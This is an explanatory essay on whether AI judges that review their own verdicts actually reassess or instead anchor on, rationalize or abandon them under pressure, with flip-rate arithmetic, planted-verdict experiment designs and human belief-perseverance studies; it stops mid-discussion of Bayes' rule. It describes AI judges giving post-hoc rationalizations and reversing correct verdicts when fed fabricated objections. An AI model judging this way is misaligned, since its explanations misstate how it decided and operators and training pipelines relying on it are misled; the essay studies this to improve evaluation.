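# Does self-reflection in AI judges revise verdicts or rationalize them?

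## What AI judges do when they are asked to reflect

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score, classify or compare texts, often the outputs of other language models. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and it spread because free-form writing is hard to grade at scale in any other way. Older automatic measures compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, and they miss much of what makes a text good. Human experts do better, but they are slow and expensive. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, treat a judge as a model together with a prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes anything. The prompt sets out the criteria, so changing the criteria creates a different judge, even if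 the model is the same. The judge returns a verdict, such as "harmful" or "not_harmful", and usually an explanation.

Many systems ask the AI judge to review its first verdict before they use it, so that it can catch a mistake or a bias or answer an objection. This step is called reflection, but it is hard to establish whether the judge actually rereads the texts and reconsiders. The second verdict might be based on the texts, on the first verdict, or on the wording of the request to look again.

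### Verdicts and their uses

A verdict can be a label, such as safe or unsafe, a score, or a pairwise choice of the better of two answers to the same question. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had their judges grade texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. A pairwise verdict can also be based on scores. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained some judges to pick a winner outright and others to score both answers, with the higher score winning. They also trained a judge that rates a single answer between 0 and 10.

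Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, meaning that their verdict can change when the two answers swap places. Judges that see one answer at a time don't have this problem. During reflection, a score can move from 3.2 to 3.6, but a label or pairwise verdict either stays the same or flips, so a judge's assessment may shift considerably without changing the label or verdict.

Judges also differ in when they write their reasons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares "thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, with judges that answer directly. One of Biskupski and Kleber's prompts puts the verdict before the explanation. A language model produces its text in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have contributed to it.

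The most visible use of judges is in benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare their models. Other benchmarks test the judges themselves. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three of these: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had also made; JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. Identifying a judge's errors requires a reference label, the answer that a benchmark's makers treat as correct.

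Companies also use judges in live products to moderate content or decide whether a draft is good enough to go out. Developers use them in training as well, where the verdict serves as a reward. A model writes several answers, the judge rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The next model therefore learns the judge's systematic errors, whereas an error on a benchmark misplaces a model in a ranking.

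### Where reflection enters

In the simplest form of reflection, the judge gives a verdict and a second message asks it to check that verdict. Designs differ in how much of the first output they include in the second message. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Capital One had the judge choose between two answers. They then gave the same model its choice, without the reasoning, and asked it to analyse whether a particular bias, such as a preference for longer answers, had influenced the choice. The judge then reconsidered in light of that analysis. Biskupski and Kleber's "second-level judge" receives the original task and the whole first output, including the explanation, and is told to correct any errors in the reasoning or the verdict. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used a more neutral version in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They showed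 people and models an earlier answer, sometimes their own and sometimes someone else's, and let them keep or revise it.

A request to look again can also put pressure on the judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, arranges this pressure in increasing levels, starting with mild doubt, then a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a fabricated report that other reviewers disagree. One protocol cycles through all of these over ten turns. At the highest level, a separate language model writes each new objection to suit the conversation so far. Only some of these messages contain anything about the text being judged. The fabricated report, for example, contains nothing the judge can check.

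Some pipelines assign the review of a verdict to a component with its own instructions. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a "Judge Agent" weighs arguments for and against a piece of writing and forms an initial judgment. A "Reflect Agent" then checks that judgment for logical consistency and completeness, and either ratifies or overrides it. This is close to meta-judging, the use of models to evaluate other models' judgments, which *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) surveys. Review by another model is not self-reflection, though the distinction is less clear than it would be between two people, since one model can fill both roles. The survey cautions that models share similar biases and that stacking them mostly checks internal consistency, which applies whether the reviewer is the same model or a different one.

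Reflection can also happen without anybody asking for it. In a refinement loop, one model writes a draft and a judge scores it. A draft below the pass mark goes back for revision, and the judge then scores the revised text, often with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues at Infobip, a communications company, show a prompt that lists the attempt number and the prior score under the heading "Attempt metadata". The prompt doesn't include an instruction to use the prior score, which applies to an earlier draft whose faults may have since been fixed. Developers of such loops tend to assume that each score is independent of the last, but in the Infobip tests, irrelevant low scores placed there lowered the ratings that most of the judges gave.

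Finally, a judge can check itself within one chain of reasoning, before it outputs a verdict. The J1 judges learned to outline criteria, write a reference answer, compare the candidates with it and re-evaluate their correctness before giving a final verdict. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) define reflection as whatever the model writes after its first candidate answer, a definition that can also be used for judges. They studied mathematics problems, not judging, and found that more than nine in ten such reflections left the answer unchanged. In a judge, the equivalent of the first candidate answer is a provisional verdict partway through the reasoning, which people who read only the last line will not see.

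### What a judge can see of its first verdict

Unlike a person, a language model asked to reconsider an answer does not remember giving it. The model works only from the text supplied with each call. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as "stateless" because the program sends the full conversation history with every request. The same page adds that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, since developers can write them. OpenAI's *conversation state* likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". Both companies will now store a conversation for a developer, but the model still works from the transcript, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input each time.

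A judge that "looks back" at its first verdict is reading a transcript, which an experimenter can edit. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with factual questions. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and a second prompt asked for a final answer. In some runs, that prompt showed the model's original choice. In others, it showed "xx" instead, and in a further experiment on a different task, it showed a wrong answer. The researchers also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, and kept that confidence out of the conversation. They could therefore record the model's first judgment without leaving it any memory of that judgment, which they call "something impossible in human participants".

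An experimenter can test how giving a first answer affects an AI judge's second answer by running the same judge on the same item with and without the first answer, as many times as the budget allows. With people, a psychologist can compare two groups, one that answers twice and one that gives only the second answer. The difference between the groups' average second answers shows how answering first affects people in general, but not what any one person would have said without answering first.

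Many current models produce a block of reasoning before they reply, and a program sends that block back with the rest of the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 can no longer edit the messages around such a block during a conversation. The restriction is meant to stop others from copying the model's abilities by training on its reasoning. An experimenter can still start a new conversation and write in a false first verdict as ordinary text. But the new conversation lacks the reasoning behind the real first verdict, so a comparison between the real and the planted verdict varies both the verdict and the presence of that reasoning.

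### Two summaries and four outcomes

In an invented example, a newspaper article reports that a city council will close a public swimming pool at the end of the year unless a buyer comes forward. Summary A is fluent and states that the council will close the pool. Summary B is clumsy but includes the condition about a buyer. The judge has to pick the more accurate summary, and the reference label is B. The judge picks A, scoring it 8 out of 10 and B 5, and explains that A is clear and covers the main decision. The operator then asks the judge to reflect on its verdict and give a final one.

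A language model's output is partly random. Suppose this first verdict was atypical, and the same judge usually gives A a 5 and B an 8 when the prompt contains no earlier verdict.

In an independent reassessment, the judge bases its second verdict on the article and the summaries, as if the first verdict did not exist. The scores land near 5 and 8, and the verdict becomes B. An independent verdict can still be wrong, and this one probably would have been if fresh calls had mostly favoured A. Independent reassessment also does not require special self-examination. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Tao and colleagues could not statistically distinguish most models' revisions from simply drawing a second answer.

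The judge may instead adjust too little. Its second reply takes the missing buyer into account but starts from the old scores, so A drops from 8 to 7 and B rises from 5 to 6. Both scores move in the right direction, but A still wins. Psychologists call this anchoring-and-adjustment, in which an estimate starts from an existing value and moves less than the evidence warrants. An operator who sees only the winner's name can't tell that the scores changed.

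The judge may instead defend its first verdict. It still gives A an 8, but its explanation is longer. It now writes that a short summary should stick to the decision itself and that the possible sale is a detail. The judge was asked to assess accuracy, but it is now favoring brevity, which is one of A's strengths. If it had already settled on the verdict and these reasons played no part, they are a rationalization. We can't tell from the text alone, because a judge that had reconsidered everything and still preferred A could have written the same explanation.

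The last possibility is that the judge capitulates and gives new reasons. It switches from A to B and explains that B preserves an important condition. The verdict is now correct and the reason is good. But if the judge had started with B, the same request would have made it switch to A, on the ground that A is easier to read. *Jagged Judges* calls a flip towards the reference label corrective and a flip away from it corrupting. A capitulating judge produces both kinds, depending on whether its first verdict was wrong or right.

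If the operator reads B, the judge may have reassessed the case or yielded to pressure. If the operator reads A, the judge may have partly adjusted its view or defended its first verdict without reconsidering it. These differences matter to someone who has to act on the answer. An independent second verdict adds only as much evidence as another call to the same judge, with the same blind spots, and the operator could have obtained it by leaving the first verdict out of the prompt. When the first verdict has influenced the second, their agreement confirms very little, but the operator may mistake it for confirmation and skip a human check. If the judge yielded to pressure, the operator may have discarded the better verdict.

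The harm from poor reflection depends on how the judge is used. In a refinement loop, a judge that adjusts its score too little keeps a repaired draft below the pass mark, so the writing model keeps revising a text that was already good enough. A content moderation judge that gives in too easily will reinstate a post because its author complained. The stakes are probably highest in training. In the creative-writing pipeline, the judgment after the Reflect Agent's review determines which of two responses enters the training data as the preferred one, and a model trained on those data has no access to the argument that preceded the decision.

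Published results on whether reflection helps conflict. Yin and colleagues measured gains for nearly every combination of model and bias, while Biskupski and Kleber found that nearly every judge got worse. A change in accuracy doesn't show which outcome produced it, since sampling a new verdict and backing down under pressure can each raise or lower accuracy. Researchers need repeated calls and altered prompts to tell the outcomes apart, because any of the four replies about the swimming pool could sound reasonable.

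## How to tell a fresh judgment from an adjusted one

An operator can send one item to an AI judge many times, in separate calls that contain no earlier verdict, and record the share of verdicts, p, that pick answer A. If p is 0.8, two fresh verdicts are both A with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both B with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. They disagree in the remaining 32% of cases. In general, two fresh verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because the order can be A then B or B then A, and each has probability p(1 − p).

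The flip rate is the share of items on which the second verdict differs from the first. If the judge reassesses each item independently, the formula predicts a flip rate of 32% on items like this one, even if the judge has found nothing wrong with its first verdict.

Now suppose the operator leaves the first verdict in the prompt and asks the judge to reconsider, and the verdict flips only 8% of the time. In the simplest model, the judge keeps its first verdict with probability a and otherwise draws a fresh one. Only fresh draws can produce a flip, so the flip rate is (1 − a) × 2p(1 − p). Solving (1 − a) × 0.32 = 0.08 gives a = 0.75, as if the judge automatically repeated its first verdict three times out of four. This number measures how strongly the second verdict depends on the first, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a judge that defends its verdict and a judge that adjusts too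 little can both have an a of 0.75.

Capitulation raises the flip rate above 32%, and so can a request whose wording changes the judge's view of the texts. The direction of the flips helps to separate these cases. For an item with p = 0.8:

| How the second verdict comes about | Flips after a first A | Flips after a first B | Flips overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| First verdict kept three times in four, otherwise a fresh draw | 5% | 20% | 8% |
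| Fresh draw, but the new wording lowers the chance of A to 30% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Reversal nine times in ten, whatever the first verdict was | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When the second verdict is independent of the first, it is just as likely to be A after a first A as after a first B, so the two middle columns add up to 100%. They add up to less when the judge holds on to its verdicts and to more when it reverses them.

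The third row matters because judges are sensitive to wording. When Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reworded the prompt for two judges without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. An operator who measures p with the original prompt and then asks the judge to reflect with a different one can mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the first verdict. The fresh calls should therefore use the reflection prompt with only the first verdict removed.

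### Why each item needs its own p

p should be computed separately for each item, because a single p for the whole benchmark can make a consistent judge look as if its first verdict influenced its second. For example, a judge might always pick A on 80 of 100 items and B on the other 20. Its pooled p is 0.8, so the formula predicts a flip rate of 32%. But this judge never changes a verdict, even when it can't see the earlier one. An analyst who used the pooled p would find no flips, conclude that a = 1, and wrongly attribute the judge's consistency to the influence of a first verdict it hadn't seen.

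Smaller differences between items cause a smaller error of the same kind. If p is 1.0 on half the items and 0.6 on the other half, the average is again 0.8, but independent verdicts disagree on 24% of items, not the 32% that the pooled formula gives. The pooled formula overshoots by twice the variance of p across items. The analyst would calculate a = 0.25 when the true value is zero. Calculating 2p(1 − p) for each item before averaging avoids this error.

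Estimating p for each item takes repeated calls, and with few calls the formula tends to underestimate disagreement. If five runs give four As and one B, putting 0.8 into the formula yields 32%. Counting the pairs of runs that disagree gives a better estimate, which here is four out of ten, or 40%. On average, the formula's estimate is 20% too low with five runs per item and 2% too low with fifty.

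### The noise floor

Repeated runs without reflection give the noise floor, the rate of change expected from chance alone. Yagubyan ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times each on 29 pairs of answers. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for their item. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate and reads it as the chance that a rerun changes the outcome, but two runs disagree more often than one run departs from the majority. If 80% of runs on an item give the same verdict, for example, 20% depart from the majority, but two runs disagree 32% of the time. An average minority share of 13.6% therefore means that two runs disagree on between 14% and 24% of items, depending on how unevenly the instability is spread across them.

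Instability varied widely between questions. The median minority share was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of the questions had a minority share above 20%. Questions about knowledge and role play were mostly stable, and those about coding, writing and reasoning were less so.

These figures are probably too high to serve as a baseline for most reflection experiments. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers close in quality, and also shuffled their order between runs, so part of the instability is position bias. A reflection prompt normally keeps the answers in the same order.

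Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, took a more direct approach and sent each prompt twice, unchanged. Five language models released in 2026 changed between 1.8% and 9.3% of their verdicts on 439 preference questions, and between 0.4% and 2.6% on 533 questions with a definite answer. The baseline flip rate therefore has to be measured on the same judge and items as the reflection test. A 5% flip rate after reflection would be about half of Claude Haiku 5.5's rate when the preference questions are simply repeated, and nearly three times GPT-6.1 Sol's.

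To study cues such as fake citations, Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that a plain repeat causes from the changes that follow a cue, and call the remainder the "excess". The same subtraction works for reflection, where a negative excess suggests that the judge is holding on to its first verdicts. An excess near zero could mean that the judge reassesses independently, or that it clings to some verdicts and abandons others under pressure, so that the two effects cancel in the average.

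### Scores

If y1 is the earlier score, x is the score the judge would have given afresh, and y2 is the score after reflection, a simple model of partial adjustment is

y2 = w × y1 + (1 − w) × x.

The weight w has the same role for scores that a had for labels. At w = 0 the earlier score has no influence, and at w = 1 the judge repeats it. When the judge in the swimming pool example adjusted too little, it lowered summary A's score from 8 to 7, while a fresh score would usually have been 5. That makes w two thirds, since 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 5 = 7. The judge raised summary B's score from 5 to 6, while a fresh score would have been 8, which gives the same weight.

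In a real case nobody knows what x would have been on that occasion, and we can learn little from a single change of score. When Yagubyan's judges scored the same answer repeatedly on a ten-point scale, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. The difference between two independent scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a one-point change is unremarkable.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing y1 at random. Suppose fresh scores for a text average 7 and w is 0.3. If the judge sees an earlier score of 2, its second score averages 5.5. If it sees a 9, its second score averages 7.6. Raising the earlier score by 7 points therefore raises the average second score by 2.1 points, and 2.1 divided by 7 is 0.3. The slope of a line fitted to the second scores, plotted against the earlier ones, gives the experimenter an estimate of w without knowing x.

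This doesn't work if y1 is the score the judge really gave and the experimenter compares different texts. Good texts get high scores both times and bad texts get low scores both times, so the points rise from left to right even when the first score has no influence on the second. The slope then equals the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between texts rather than chance. Yagubyan estimates that share at 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. An experimenter who asked this judge to score a set of texts twice, in separate calls, would find a slope of about 0.77 and might wrongly report heavy anchoring. A randomly assigned y1 is unrelated to the quality of the text, so only the influence of y1 can explain a slope.

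An earlier score can also have an effect that doesn't depend on its size, because its presence may suggest that the text has already failed once or that somebody expects a strict assessment. The formula represents this effect as a constant, b, added to the second score. Suppose a judge's fresh scores average 7. If it ignores the earlier score's value but deducts a point whenever the prompt mentions one, its scores average 6. If it makes no fixed deduction but gives the earlier score a weight of 0.2, and the earlier scores in the experiment average 2, its scores also average 6, because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6. Comparing prompts with and without a score therefore can't distinguish these two judges. Varying the earlier score can, because the first judge's average stays the same while the second's rises by 0.2 for each point added to the earlier score.

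Kapetanovic and colleagues found something close to the flat line in the judge they tested most closely, where adding the block with the earlier score mattered much more than the number in it. But every score they used was below the pass mark, so the line could still jump where the earlier score becomes a pass. An experiment to separate these two effects should use earlier scores from the whole scale and include a version of the prompt that mentions an earlier assessment without giving its result.

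### Why stability does not show independence

A low flip rate can't show whether the judge reconsidered and reached the same conclusion or merely repeated itself.

For an item with p = 0.99, the flip rate is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, if the second verdict is independent of the first. If the judge keeps its first verdict three times in four and decides afresh otherwise, the rate is about 0.5%. Over 100 such items, the operator would expect two flips in the first case and one or none in the second, a difference far too small to detect. At p = 1 there are no flips in either case, however many items the operator collects.

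Many judges are close to this limit, especially at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini's minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% at temperature zero, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 13.9% to 7.9%.

Norman and colleagues also ran their judges at temperature zero and measured how consistently each one repeated its verdicts across separate calls. On a scale where 1 is perfect repetition, the average was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3 8B at 0.992, also had the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the answer shown first would repeat its verdicts perfectly without reading either answer. Qwen's verdicts were almost identical even though each came from a separate call and was independent of the others.

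To test whether a second verdict is independent of the first, an experimenter has to change what the judge sees of its first verdict. Kumaran and colleagues hid it, which gives the distribution of fresh verdicts with everything else unchanged. Hiding it isn't enough for a nearly deterministic judge, because a judge that chose A will choose A again whether or not the prompt shows its first verdict. The experimenter has to tell that judge it chose B.

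Swapping the judge's earlier verdict reveals a large difference. With p = 0.99, an independent judge still picks A 99% of the time after reading that it picked B. A judge with a = 0.75 picks A only 25% of the time, since it keeps the planted B in three cases out of four and draws afresh in the rest. If the experimenter assigns the planted verdict at random, the judge ends on A with probability a + (1 − a)p after a planted A, and with probability (1 − a)p after a planted B. The difference between these probabilities is a, so this design doesn't need dozens of fresh calls per item to estimate p. Estimating a this way for labels corresponds to estimating w from a slope.

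Strictly speaking, the result applies only to planted verdicts. A judge may give up a verdict more easily if it would never have reached that verdict itself, or if the verdict comes without reasoning. If so, the swap underestimates how strongly the judge sticks to its real verdicts.

Randomization also has to cover anything that accompanies the first verdict, such as its position in a list. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, describes an experiment in which one model wrote four candidate answers to each of 200 school mathematics problems and a second model, acting as judge, picked one. When the original answer was listed first, the judge chose it 79% of the time. The judge also seemed able to tell right answers from wrong ones, keeping the original in 93% of the cases where it was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. When Reitich shuffled the same four candidates, the judge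 chose the original 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from a random pick, and about equally often whether it was right or wrong. It still chose whichever answer was listed first in 68% of cases, which indicates that most of its apparent preference for the original had been a preference for the first position.

### Accuracy after reflection

An operator usually cares less about independence than about whether the final verdicts are better. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived a formula for this from two rates. Let k be the share of right verdicts that the judge keeps, and c the share of wrong verdicts that it corrects. If Acc1 is the accuracy before reflection, the accuracy afterwards is

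Acc2 = Acc1 × k + (1 − Acc1) × c.

The first term counts the verdicts that were right and stayed right, and the second counts those that were wrong and became right. Reflection helps when the corrective flips outnumber the corrupting ones, that is, when (1 − Acc1) × c is larger than Acc1 × (1 − k). Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

c > (1 − k) × Acc1 / (1 − Acc1).

The last factor is the number of right verdicts for every wrong one. Reitich points out that this ratio is 3 for a judge with 75% accuracy and 19 for a judge with 95%. At 95%, a judge that changes more than one in nineteen of its right verdicts to wrong ones will end up less accurate, even if it corrects every error.

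If a reflection step keeps 96% of right verdicts and corrects 30% of wrong ones, it would make a judge with 75% accuracy better and a judge with 95% accuracy worse. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the first judge starts with 750 right, loses 30 of them and gains 75, finishing at 79.5%. The second starts with 950 right, loses 38 and gains only 15, finishing at 92.7%. The second judge gets worse because it starts with more right verdicts that the step can overturn and fewer wrong ones that it can correct.

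Yang and colleagues measured both rates in models that answered the same questions twice. The models were not acting as judges, but the same arithmetic applies. On school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, as it kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, although it kept more of its right answers (96.8%) and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones. A model with GPT-4 Turbo's two rates but a starting accuracy of 71.0% would have gained more than four points.

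The errors of an accurate model may also be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models their own wrong solutions to check. DeepSeek-Chat, which had solved 94% of 500 problems, corrected 5 of its 30 errors. GPT-3.5, with 66.4% accuracy, corrected 45 of 168. Li tested only wrong solutions, so we can't tell whether reflection would have helped overall. It would have raised accuracy only if DeepSeek-Chat spoiled fewer than 5 of its 470 right solutions, or GPT-3.5 fewer than 45 of its 332. Because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

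*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if a system repeats the reflection step and both rates stay constant, accuracy settles at c / (1 − k + c). This level doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. It is about 84% for Llama3-8B and about 88% for GPT-4 Turbo, so repeated rounds would raise the first model's accuracy and lower the second's. The same level is the break-even point, since reflection helps a judge exactly when its accuracy is below it.

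Accuracy totals alone don't reveal k and c. Reitich re-examines a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The model might have corrected none of its 9 errors and made 8 right answers wrong, or corrected all 9 and made 17 right answers wrong. The first pattern would suggest that the model can't find its mistakes, and the second that it finds them all but also changes many right answers.

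A high correction rate can arise by chance. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of being right on every item and draws its second verdict afresh. It will correct 80% of its errors but keep only 80% of its right verdicts, so its accuracy will stay at 80%. On average, a fresh draw from an unchanged distribution turns as many right verdicts wrong as wrong verdicts right. The same is true of a mixture of fresh draws and repeated verdicts, whatever the value of a. Unchanged accuracy is therefore compatible with a second verdict that is completely independent of the first and with one that always repeats it. A gain larger than sampling error requires reflection to make the judge more likely to favor the right answer.

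The same reasoning can distinguish better judgment from mere willingness to change. If a new prompt only makes the judge redraw its verdict more often, changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong should rise in the same proportion. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B and averaged the results over three benchmarks. When they simply asked the question again, the model corrected 29.3% of its wrong answers and changed 9.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. A prompt that encouraged confidence roughly halved both figures, to 14.6% and 3.8%, much as less frequent redrawing alone would. A prompt that told the model to look for errors raised the first figure to 48.7%, 1.7 times the original rate, but raised the second to 32.2%, 3.5 times the original rate.

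## Why people keep their first judgments

In the 1970s, long before anyone used a language model as a judge, psychologists found a way to measure how much of a judgment survives after the evidence for it is discredited. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of how well they understood other people. The students then received scores that the experimenters had assigned at random before the test. Later, the experimenters told the students about the deception.

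Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, report that the students understood and accepted this explanation. But students with high scores still rated their own ability higher than students with low scores did, and expected to do better in future. The two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. In the second, observers who watched a student receive the score and overheard the explanation also kept the impression the false score had given them. Because the observers' own abilities were never in question, vanity can't be the whole cause.

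Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after the evidence that created it has been discredited. In an everyday argument, nobody can say exactly how far a person should shift. But when experimenters invent all the evidence and then discredit it, the belief should return to where it would have been without that evidence, and any remaining distance measures the perseverance. Randomly assigning people to different evidence lets experimenters attribute that distance to the evidence, just as randomly planting a first verdict lets them attribute its effect on an AI judge's later verdict to the planting.

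### Explanations that outlive the evidence

Anderson and colleagues studied a question in which students had no personal stake, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. Each participant read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw their answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter chose risk in half of the booklets and caution in the rest. In the first experiment, with 70 Stanford students, everyone who read the cases also wrote a page explaining the pattern. Two thirds of these students then learned that the experimenters had invented either the firefighters' careers or their test answers. This weakened their belief in the pattern slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

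The second experiment tested whether writing the explanation mattered. It had 60 students in groups of ten, and this time the experimenters told the debriefed groups that both the careers and the test answers were fictitious. For each measure of belief, the table gives the gap between students who had read opposite versions. If the debriefing had worked completely, the last two columns would be close to zero.

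| Measure of belief | Never debriefed | Debriefed, wrote no explanation | Debriefed after writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk-taking of good firefighters minus that of bad ones (percentage points) | 111 | 54 | 74 |
| The same difference on new test questions (percentage points) | 81 | 36 | 68 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

Among participants who wrote no explanation, a little under half of the gap remained after the debriefing on the first two measures, and on the third the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Among those who wrote one, between two thirds and five sixths of the gap remained. The groups were small, and the effect of explaining was significant on all three measures combined but not on the first alone. The experiment also had no group that wrote explanations without being debriefed, so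 writing may have strengthened the belief from the start or made the debriefing less effective.

The proposed mechanism is that people who notice a pattern look for an explanation, and the explanation they find doesn't depend on the cases that prompted it. Students who had read that risk-takers succeed described a brave firefighter who saved people from a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. Students who had read the reverse described a firefighter who weighed the dangers while a reckless one plunged in. Neither story mentions the two people in the booklet, so each remains just as plausible after the student learns that those people never existed. One student warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

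The students' explanations offer some support for this account. In the first experiment, students who gave a general cause kept more of their belief than those who merely restated that one firefighter took more risks than the other. The tendency was the same in the second experiment, but weaker and not significant. Students who already found the pattern convincing may have been more inclined to look for a general cause, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence than this correlation.

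An AI judge's explanation of its first verdict is the equivalent of the written page. If the judge wrote that a short summary should stick to the main decision, and the second prompt includes that explanation, the principle will still seem to favor summary A even after someone has shown that the original score was a mistake.

### What weakens the effect

Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller "process" debriefing, in which they described belief perseverance itself and how it might affect the student. This generally removed the false beliefs students had formed about themselves. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, tested a similar idea on memories of a filmed theft. They used leading questions to suggest false details, such as a red jacket on a woman who had worn a gray one. About a week after an ordinary debriefing, some participants still endorsed the false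 details. In a second study with 439 people, a debriefing that named and described those details eliminated the effect.

The firefighter result has also held up in a much larger sample. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) gave 366 people an invented study in which risk-takers made better firefighters. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship, the average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after people read the study, and fell only to 5.10 after they learned it was fictitious. About 65% of the shift remained, which is close to what Anderson and colleagues found, although these participants didn't have to write an explanation.

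Siebert and Siebert also report that 68.5% of the participants showed perseverance, but this figure is less reliable than the average shift. They counted anyone whose opinion had risen after the false study and was still at least 0.2 points above its starting value after the retraction. Each measurement used a different random selection of questions, so some people whose opinions had fully returned would be counted by chance. The same kind of noise floor affects flip rates in AI judges. In the average shift, random errors in both directions largely cancel.

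The same experiment compared ways of undoing the damage in the 251 people who had shown perseverance. A control group completed an unrelated questionnaire and stayed where it was, at 5.25. Another group read a description of belief perseverance with an example and a warning, and its average fell from 5.32 to 4.73, against a starting value of 3.97. A group that read three arguments for the opposite view fell much further, from 5.40 to 3.87, slightly below its starting value of 3.99. (A third technique had people write such arguments themselves, which belongs with the consider-the-opposite trials discussed later.)

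The ready-made arguments gave participants new evidence about firefighters, so they may not be the better remedy they appear to be. Even if the average returned to its starting point, the false study could still have been influencing participants, offset by an equal influence from the arguments. The warning contained nothing about firefighting, so the drop that followed it is better evidence that people discounted the false study. Even with the warning, though, participants could tell which way the experimenters wanted them to move, and some may have gone along with it.

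Belief perseverance is weaker in other settings. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) found it in 364 of 876 people (42%) on a real-life issue. *Unringing the bell* studied people who had come to believe in a false event from their own past. A debriefing cut the share of believers from 52% to 6.8%, and the share was still only 8% three days later. *Debriefing works* reports a similar result for invented news stories a week after a detailed debriefing. Some people still had a memory of a story, but most of them no longer believed it.

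Impressions of other people may survive a retraction less reliably than Ross and colleagues' results with observers suggest. *Did he or didn't he?* combined three experiments on retracted information about a person and found no conclusive evidence that the information still affected how likable people thought the person was or what they inferred about that person. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but the experiments together don't support a general rule that people keep whatever they first believed.

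The differences are probably due in part to how much other support a person can find for a belief. Someone may believe in a false event from their past almost entirely because the experimenter said it happened, so they have little reason to keep believing it once the experimenter takes it back. But they can support a theory about firefighters with what they already know about courage and danger. If so, an AI judge should give up a simple factual mistake more easily than a preference for a style of writing, because it can keep finding new reasons for the preference.

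### When keeping a belief is reasonable

Anderson and colleagues themselves warn against treating all perseverance as irrational. Someone whose theory has done well in many tests has good grounds to distrust a single contrary result, and would make worse predictions by changing the theory every time one appeared. Participants in their experiment had only two invented cases as support, but even invented cases can lead a reader to notice a real cause or recall real firefighters, and the debriefing does not discredit those.

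They reply that random assignment led students to opposite conclusions with equal ease. The true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than people originally thought, so the group as a whole must have made errors. But each student could still have judged sensibly from the arguments that came to mind.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the disagreement more exact. When a person thinks of a convincing story in support of a belief, the odds that the belief is true should change as follows:

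new odds = old odds × (chance of finding such a story if the belief is true) / (chance of finding one if it is false).

Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that risk-takers make better firefighters. If the student would find a convincing story 90% of the time when this is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the ratio of these rates is 1.5, and finding one should raise the probability to 60%. If the student would find one 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

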